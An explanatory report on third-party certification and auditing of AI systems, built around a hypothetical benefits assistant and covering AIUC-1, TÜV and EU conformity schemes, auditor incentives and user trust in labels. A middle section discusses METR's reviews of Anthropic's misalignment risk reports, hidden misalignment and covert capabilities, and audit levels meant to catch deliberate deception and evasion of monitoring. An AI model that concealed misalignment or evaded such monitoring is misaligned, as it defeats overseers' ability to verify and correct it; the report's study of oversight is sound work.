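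AIUC illustrates how its requirements work together with the example of an agent that can issue refunds. The company has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that the number or value of its transactions is limited, and that the software records every tool use. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to make an unauthorised refund. The report records the results, any repairs and the remaining risk, and the customer decides whether that risk is acceptable.

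One requirement is that companies whose agents generate text or speech must appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The company should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. The test report must describe the types of error tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for repairs. The requirement sets no maximum hallucination rate, so a buyer has to read the report to find out how often the agent was wrong.

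The company also has much control over the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and effects on society. Zeltser advises buyers to look at the testing behind these requirements and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that AIUC updates the requirements every quarter, so buyers should also ask which edition the auditor used.

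AIUC also offers insurance for certified agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the first policy, for a company that makes AI voices, covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC said at its launch that its policies would cover up to $50 million in losses and be backed by established insurers.

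Insurance can compensate for an error but does not make the next answer more likely to be right. If the benefits assistant's provider had such a policy, the city would need to know whose losses it covers, because a policy that covers only the provider's losses might do nothing for a client who missed out on food aid. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests and sells the insurance, which creates a conflict of interest.

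In October 2026, the scheme's owner, AIUC, joined with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, to offer a certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used type of audit report on a service company's controls.

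### Other certificates for systems

The TÜV organisations, German inspection companies best known for testing cars, will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. TÜV-Verband's November 2026 announcement, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, promises independent evidence of which quality and safety requirements a system meets in actual use. The pilot partners included the Baden-Württemberg state police.

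Companies will be able to choose among three certificates (Hesse, 2026, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*). AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, the certifier assesses the risks of a particular use, then uses documents and site visits to check how the provider limits them. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs. The final criteria will take account of what the organisations learned from the pilots.

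A German city that wanted evidence of the benefits assistant's accuracy would probably need AI Assurance. It would still have to check which properties the certifier selected, because an assistant could handle misspelled questions well and still get a quarter of disability questions wrong.

Austria already has a similar scheme. TRUSTIFAI is a joint venture of the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a company announcement, says that TRUSTIFAI looks for gaps and inspects the system, and TÜV AUSTRIA can then certify it for a defined use. The assessment covers performance, robustness, secure software development and data protection. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* says that TRUSTIFAI's audit catalogue turns technical, legal and ethical requirements into criteria auditors can check.

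MISSION KI, a German project, produced a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a company first analyses how much protection its use of AI needs, which determines the requirements to focus on. It then completes a test covering six dimensions of quality and receives a report on how far it complies. Companies can run the whole test themselves, in which case the report is a self-assessment, not a certificate. It may still help a public buyer compare small suppliers that cannot afford an outside audit.

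The IEEE, an international organisation of engineers, certifies AI against ethical criteria. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists these as transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A bias check might reveal the assistant's poor results on disability, but the criteria do not include overall accuracy. The IEEE also certifies professionals under the same name, so a buyer should check whether a certificate covers the product or one of the provider's employees.

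In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). The language-model scheme seems the closest match to the benefits office's main concern, provided that BSI's test uses questions like the ones caseworkers ask.

| Scheme | What it covers | What a buyer of the benefits assistant could learn |
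|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of its AI work | Whether the provider has working procedures for testing and handling errors |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent, with the tools and data in the scope | How often outside testers found hallucinations, if the provider shares their report |
| TÜV AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety outside the high-risk category | Little, if the city's use is high-risk |
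| TÜV AI Risk Coverage | The provider's measures against the risks of a particular use | How the provider limits harm from wrong answers |
| TÜV AI Assurance | The same, plus tests of selected properties | How the assistant did in those tests |
| TRUSTIFAI | A system's quality for a defined use | Whether the assistant met the requirements for caseworkers' questions |
| MISSION KI | The quality of low-risk systems, usually by self-assessment | How the provider rates its own product |
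| IEEE CertifAIEd | Transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Possibly, whether the assistant serves disabled clients worse |
| BSI language-model scheme | The performance of language models | Possibly, how often the assistant is right |

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The schemes above are voluntary, unlike the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists, including decisions about public benefits. The provider checks that its quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plans meet the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A CE mark on the benefits assistant would therefore not mean that an outsider had tested it.

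AI in products that already need an outside assessment under their own laws, such as many medical devices, must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this task. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards, but must use a notified body if no such standards are available. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products.

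Some systems, such as emotion recognition in a medical device, fall under both the AI Act and a product law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis of the EU's reform proposal, the provider of such a system should follow the product law's procedure instead of doing two assessments.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards matter because the Act is vague about things such as accuracy. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that they should make it easier to turn the law into concrete procedures.

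Delays to the standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028. The European Parliament backed the new dates in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The changes became law in July. Work on the standards was still under way in September, according to TRUSTIFAI's announcement. The Commission must request standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws, so that companies can follow one set.

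Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 generally has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't been modified. A European city that bought the benefits assistant today might have to wait until 2030 for the provider's declaration, unless it wrote an earlier date into the contract.

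### When the system changes after the test

The hardest technical problem for certifiers is that AI systems keep changing. The company behind the underlying model may update it, the provider may rewrite the assistant's instructions, and the city may connect the assistant to client files. Even a small change can have a large effect, as it did when OpenAI changed two settings for ARC-AGI-3.

A provider that updated its product every month would need 12 assessments a year if each certificate applied only to one exact version, but a certificate that covered every future version would guarantee very little. AIUC's solution is to list changes that should trigger a reassessment, including a new model, prompt, data source, tool or permission, a new group of users, and a serious incident. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, as long as the provider can show that the rest is unaffected.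 Showing this may be difficult for the benefits assistant, because a new instruction to give shorter answers might seem harmless but lead the assistant to leave out exceptions.

The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers thus have an incentive to describe updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass.

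Regular retests catch changes that nobody reported, but only after a delay. Suppose the office asks 2,000 questions a week, and an update reduces the assistant's accuracy from 92% to 85% the day after a quarterly test. Caseworkers would receive about 1,800 extra wrong answers before the next test. A provider could shorten the delay by running the certifier's questions automatically after every update, though the certifier should still keep some questions secret.

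A provider that builds on another company's model may not know when the model changes. Its contract with that company should give it advance notice of updates, and ideally the right to keep using the version the certifier tested. The city needs the same notice from the provider.

### Reading a certificate for the benefits assistant

Suppose the provider received a certificate in April 2026 and sends it to the city. The city can compare each entry with how its caseworkers use the assistant.

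| Question | Entry in the certificate or test report | What the city should conclude or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | 3.0, with the January 2026 rulebook | The office uses 3.1 with the October rulebook. Has the certifier assessed the changes? |
| Which use? | Trained caseworkers asking single questions in English | This matches the office's use. It excludes whole cases and direct access for clients. |
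| Which data and tools? | The model, its instructions and the rulebook search | The certificate will not cover a link to client files if the city adds one. |
| Which requirements? | The certifier's own criteria for reliable AI, 2026 edition | Ask for the full text. |
| What did the certifier test? | 200 questions, each asked once | About 16 would be on disability in the usual mix. The test did not measure consistency. |
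| What was the pass mark? | 90% right overall | There was no separate mark for disability, where the assistant does worst. |
| What was the result? | "Passed" | Ask for the score, the confidence interval and the number of attempts. |
| Who accredited the certifier? | UKAS, for ISO/IEC 42001 | This accreditation does not cover tests of a system's accuracy. |
| When does it expire? | April 2027, with one surveillance check in October 2026 | Ask for the October results, and check that the certifier has not suspended the certificate. |

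This certificate is some evidence that version 3.0 was reasonably accurate, but it gives caseworkers no reason to follow the current version on disability questions. The provider's own statement, which gives a figure of 75% for those questions, is more useful to them even though no outsider has confirmed it.

### What a proof can certify

Certifiers usually rely on tests, which cover only the cases tried. A mathematical proof can show that a program has a stated property for every permitted input.

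Suppose the benefits assistant passes a client's details to an ordinary program that calculates whether she is eligible. The program accepts monthly incomes from $0 to $10,000, deductions from $0 to $5,000 and households of one to ten people, which gives about 500 million combinations in whole dollars. Suppose also that it gives the wrong answer only when a client's income is exactly at the limit, which is a single dollar amount for each household size and deduction. The fault would affect about one combination in 10,000, and 500 random tests would miss it 95% of the time. But nobody could prove that the program follows the eligibility formula for every input until the fault was fixed.

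A proof covers only the property it states. If the formula leaves out the deduction for travel to hospital appointments, the program will refuse that deduction every time, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct, but the language model might misread the client's income in a letter.

Providers can't prove in this way that the assistant gives good advice, because nobody has defined good advice precisely enough. They may be able to prove narrower claims about the software around the model, such as that a warning appears whenever a question carries the label "disability". But if another part of the system attaches the label and misses one disability question in ten, caseworkers would see no warning on those questions, even though the proof is correct.

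A proof can also apply to the test rather than the system. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes how the testing firm Verify AI assessed an insurer's public chatbot about safe driving, as part of a Singapore programme. The firm had a language model write questions from the chatbot's knowledge base to measure accuracy, and asked further questions to check whether the chatbot answered consistently and whether it refused any questions. It used a method called sequential model checking to build formal proofs that the evaluation was statistically correct. Such a proof can guarantee that the test rarely gives a misleading result for the kind of questions it uses, but not that the chatbot's answers are right or that drivers will ask similar questions.

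## How much a third party's assessment is worth

A third party's assessment adds to the provider's own claims only if the assessor is willing to report bad results. The provider usually picks and pays the assessor, so an assessor that reports bad results may lose the client to a more lenient rival. Evidence from other fields shows that this arrangement can make assessments badly misleading, and that changing how assessors are chosen, paid and checked can fix much of the problem.

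Suppose an assessor charges the benefits assistant's provider $50,000 a year, and the provider will stay for five years if it passes. Failing the provider would cost the assessor four future fees, or $200,000. If an undeserved certificate has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $4 million to make honesty more profitable, but at a 50% chance, a penalty above $400,000 would be enough. Losing its reputation can be part of the assessor's penalty, but only if buyers can find out which assessors are lenient.

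### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants likely to pollute heavily must be audited every year. Each plant normally picks and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A random 240 plants kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

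Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

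Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed. AI assessments are also harder to repeat than pollution readings, since the system may have changed and graders may disagree about what counts as a right answer. But a second assessor can at least regrade stored answers. Suppose the first assessor reports that the benefits assistant got 460 of 500 questions right, but overlooked 40 mistakes among those 460. A second assessor who carefully regraded a random 50 of the 460 would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

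### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

An assessment can also mislead buyers because of who applies for it, a problem economists call adverse selection. A dishonest company has more to gain from a seal of approval than one that customers already trust, so a seal that is cheap and easy to get may attract the companies that least deserve it.

Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, found that 5.4% of websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Edelman drew the sites from a list of more than half a million popular ones and judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software checked whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with the rival BBBOnline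 seal were slightly more trustworthy than average.

If TRUSTe had accepted every applicant, untrustworthy sites would have needed to be only about 2.2 times as likely to apply as other sites to produce this result. The data are from 2006 and measure spam and harmful software more than privacy, which the seal was about. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

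For AI certificates, the remedy is a requirement that costs worse providers more to meet, as in Spence's model. If a certifier asks only for written policies, a provider whose assistant is 92% accurate and one whose assistant is 85% accurate could write equally good policies for the same cost. If the certifier instead required at least 450 right answers on 500 fresh questions, the better assistant would pass about 95% of the time and the worse one less than 0.1% of the time. The second provider would then have little reason to pay the certification fee, unless it could keep retaking the test.

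There seems to be no study like Edelman's for AI certificates. Selection could also work the other way at first, if the early applicants are companies that already take testing seriously.

### The several roles of AIUC

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance. It also issues the certificates that qualify companies for that insurance, as Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Auditors have a reason to be lenient too, because the companies they assess choose them and they compete for repeat business.

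Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes losses, whereas a rating agency had no such stake in the bonds it rated.

The reply has some merit, but how much depends on the insurance contracts. If, for example, the established insurers behind AIUC's policies carried 90% of the risk, a $1 million loss would cost AIUC only $100,000, which it might earn back in fees and premiums. The incentive also applies only to harms that lead to claims. If a client never appeals against a wrong decision, no insurer will pay anything.

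In its submission to financial regulators, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warns that if a few assessors or test methods dominate, they can become "a source of correlated false confidence". For instance, if one certifier's test omits disability questions, every assistant it certifies could have the same undetected weakness. The new partnership with the AICPA brings in an older professional body. However, Zeltser notes that auditors promising "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of the AICPA's own scheme, SOC 2.

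### Levels of assurance for AI companies

An assessor who has spent three weeks sending questions to a model and one who has spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most advanced models, so that readers can tell such reports apart. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, AIUC and other organisations that assess AI and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

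| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a system, through the interface that software developers use, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
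| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, training and testing records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Carelessness, and test results that the company chose because they looked good | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, and skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Every model and process, with monitoring over several years | Most concealment, including large training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
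| 4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the third and fourth.

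Auditors can be right about the part they examined and still give a false impression of the whole. A company might submit its safest product for audit while running a riskier model internally, or change the software around a model after the audit. The proposal therefore calls for each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and for the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change.

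The requirements for independence also become stricter at each level. At the first, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also earn their income from a range of clients and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. At the third, someone other than the audited company must pay them. The paper calls for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors. A central fund like the one in Gujarat is an obvious candidate, and insurers or groups of buyers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

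These prices would rule out such an audit for most small providers, but the benefits office needs something much simpler. If two specialists each graded the same 500 answers, at ten minutes an answer, the work would take about 167 hours and cost about $10,000 at $60 an hour. Twenty cities with the same eligibility rules could split the bill at $500 each, and the assessor would then have no reason to please the provider.

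### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment in October 2026 about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The assessment shows how much a one-line verdict can leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

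Anthropic's argument had eight main claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm undetected. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's judgement of this case. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version,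 which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long a conclusion will hold depends on the reason for it. Suppose for simplicity that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one and to get past the safeguards. The numbers below are invented.

| Why the risk is low | Misaligned | Capable | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk if the next model is certainly capable |
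|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capabilities | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Good alignment | 0.2% | 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An assessor could truthfully call the risk low in both cases today, but it would stay low as models improved only in the second. METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about later ones, even if Anthropic trains and monitors them in the same way.

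METR drew the same distinction more sharply in an earlier review. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. That evidence included an internal survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

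The benefits office could run into a similar problem. An assessor might agree with the provider that the assistant causes few wrong decisions, but only because caseworkers currently check every answer against the rulebook. If the city then told them to skip this check to save time, the assessor's agreement would no longer apply.

### Access, editing and independence

Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's October review "relatively lightweight". Readers know how it was conducted only because METR disclosed the details. The review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to remove passages from the review or block its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, without altering the conclusions.

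The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also set criteria for evaluators, such as holding no equity in the company they assess. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

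Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment with the new level of access, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which ones depended on the missing evidence. Outsiders learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, but they have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

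Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to deserve that trust. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

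Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the new terms, which remove the veto but still let Anthropic control access. An assessor may soften its criticism to keep that access, even if it is unpaid. Money is less of a concern, since METR did at least some of this work unpaid. METR (2026) discloses that it wrote its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

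METR's record offers some reassurance. It criticised both risk reports, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic on a point of substance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such public criticism would be unlikely from an assessor that simply approved whatever it saw, though it can't show whether METR left anything out.

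### What policymakers should do

Supporters of third-party assessment want governments to help the industry grow. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It predicted that the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market. The government proposed a consortium to develop standards for the profession and an £11 million innovation fund. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which is the usual argument for making it a profession.

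In the EU, the think tank interface has called for governments to do more testing themselves and for grants and competitions to build up independent assessors. Public money could make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may also prefer favorable assessments.

Developers tend to stress flexibility in how outside assessors are used. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sees assessors as a source of different methods and extra expertise, and says the mix of uses depends on the model. This would suit a developer that wants help with a specialised test, but a buyer who wants an independent check needs someone other than the developer to decide what the assessor examines.

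The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, sees benefits in third-party assessment but warns against rushing it. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff overlook, but says researchers still find it very hard to design tests that measure what they intend. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

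CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law gives employers much discretion over whether it covers their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke it.

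Small providers could afford an assessment that checks only documents, but it might attract the providers with the worst products and give users false comfort. A thorough assessment would be more informative, but its cost could leave the market to large companies. Matching the assessment to the possible harm could ease this conflict, since an assistant that looks up office hours needs much less scrutiny than one that advises on eligibility. Public buyers could also pay for shared tests, as in the example of the twenty cities.

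### Questions to ask an assessor

A buyer can ask any assessor the questions below, whether it issues certificates or only writes reports. A high pass rate may only mean that providers wait to apply until they are ready, but an assessor that has never failed anyone should be able to explain why.

| Question | Reassuring answer for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Who chose you? | The city, or a body that assigns assessors. |
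| Who pays you, and does the fee depend on the result? | A group of cities pays a fixed fee, whatever we find. |
| What else do you sell to the provider? | Nothing. We do not advise it or insure it. |
| How many applicants failed last year? | Nine out of 40. We publish the figure every year. |
| Did you test the assistant or read the provider's documents? | We asked it 500 new questions, including 100 on disability. |
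| Could the provider edit or block your report? | It could correct factual errors. We list every change it asked for. |
| Who checks your work? | Another assessor regrades 50 of our answers, chosen at random. |
| What does your conclusion depend on? | Caseworkers make the final decision and have time to check the rulebook. |
| What would make you withdraw it? | A new model, a change in the rules, or accuracy below 90% in the monthly checks. |

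## How users respond to certificates and labels

People say they want independent certificates for AI, but experiments have had mixed results on whether a certificate makes them trust a system more. Labels raised trust when the same people judged AI both with and without them, but when each person saw only one version of a system, a certificate made almost no difference to trust. None of these experiments tested whether certificates help people follow right answers and reject wrong ones.

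### What people say they want

Hesse reports that 73% of 1,009 people surveyed in Germany in 2026 called voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they would most trust to test the safety of AI, 55% chose independent testing organisations and only 6% chose manufacturers. Support for compulsory checks was even higher. *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (Neiss, 2026) reports that 94% wanted mandatory independent tests before high-risk systems go into use, and 91% wanted new tests after major changes or updates.

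The polling firm forsa conducted the survey for TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV organisations, which sell such tests. The association quoted the 73% when it announced the organisations' joint certification programme. The figures may still be accurate, but calling a seal important is easy, and a respondent who does so may never look for one.

### A label that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and surveyed a sample of 302 that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. They used an existing seal, the Digital Trust Label, which requires a provider to pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

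Survey participants each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as planning a route, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness. They rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the label and asked participants to repeat the ratings, imagining that the AI had earned it.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label | Rise |
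|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

The label helped more when the stakes were high, but people still trusted a labelled AI with a high-stakes decision less than an unlabelled AI with a low-stakes one. The label's true effect is probably smaller than the measured effect, because everyone rated the AI without the label first and could easily guess which way the researchers expected their ratings to move. There was also no control group that rated the AI twice without the label.

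The interviewees thought the label dealt well with their worries about data, such as who could see it and how companies stored it, but less well with their worries about performance. One interviewee wanted a criterion showing that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than just 80%. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

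The label has a section on reliability, but one of its requirements is that the provider protect the service from interruption. An assistant could meet that requirement by being available all day, even if many of its answers were wrong. Of the 12 interviewees, eight said the reliability criteria covered what they expected from the term. Only two said the same about the criteria for "fair user interaction".

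### Certificates that made almost no difference

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. (The abstract gives €10,000, but the full text and the results use €100,000.) Three of the four groups had an AI adviser called FinBot. One of these groups read nothing about its quality, one read that TÜV had certified it, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

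| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality information | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| FinBot, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| FinBot, mathematically proven | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three FinBot groups were not statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median in the proof group as a hint that proofs may affect what people do without affecting the trust they report. The hint is weak because many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median by thousands of euros. The averages for the proof group and the group without information differ by about €4,300, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600.

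The proof did raise participants' ratings of how well they understood FinBot, from 2.95 to 3.30 out of 5. The researchers did not test whether participants actually understood it better. The study materials explained little about what such a proof involves, so the feeling may have been unjustified.

News about investment results had a much larger effect. At the end, the researchers randomly assigned participants to learn that their investments had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. People rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, although they had read that the market was partly responsible. One investment result is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, but people gave it a lot of weight, as they did with the model's score in the speed-dating experiments.

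Tausch and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which certification seals had no effect on trust in AI. Even a seal for mathematical proof had no effect, though people considered it more important than seals for transparency or training data. In an earlier survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser, but these stated preferences may be equally poor predictors of how certification affects their trust.

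### Why the results conflict

Chance probably doesn't explain the conflict. The label in the Swiss survey raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the FinBot results are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 0.13.

Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that once trust passes a tipping point, a seal can't raise it further. This fits the Swiss finding that the label raised trust more for high-stakes uses, which people trusted less to begin with. It does not explain the FinBot result very well, because trust in the FinBot without quality information was equivalent to about 54 on a scale of 0 to 100. The Swiss participants started at 49 for high-stakes uses and 67 for low-stakes ones, and the label raised both. This comparison is rough because the questions differed.

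A more likely reason is that the Swiss participants judged the same AI with and without a label, while each FinBot participant saw only one version. Someone who sees only a certified FinBot can't compare it with an uncertified one, and may hardly notice the certificate. If this is right, a seal would have more influence on a city official comparing three assistants than on the caseworkers who later use the one the city bought.

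The wording may also have mattered. The certified group read that TÜV had checked FinBot's standards and processes, but that this check did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. People who took this seriously had little reason to trust its investments more. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the proof group read that FinBot reliably delivered the right results and did not trust it more either.

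Without such a caveat, people may read too much into a seal. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered business and security practices, but it led shoppers to expect better products. Similarly, a caseworker who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 seal beside the benefits assistant might assume that someone has checked the assistant's answers. The provider could prevent this with a note under the seal: "This certificate covers how we manage our AI work. The certifier did not test how often the assistant is right."

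### Grades, and products without one

Unlike a seal, which shows only that a product passed, a graded label can also show that it did badly. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, had 100 people rate 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Twelve of the products had a traffic-light label, with red, yellow or green showing how far the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. The other four had no label.

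Higher grades increased people's trust in the products, their acceptance of them, their stated intention to use them and the price they were willing to pay. Advertising slogans had no such effect, and the grades did not change people's opinions of the brands. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the grades, trusting products graded green more and those graded red less.

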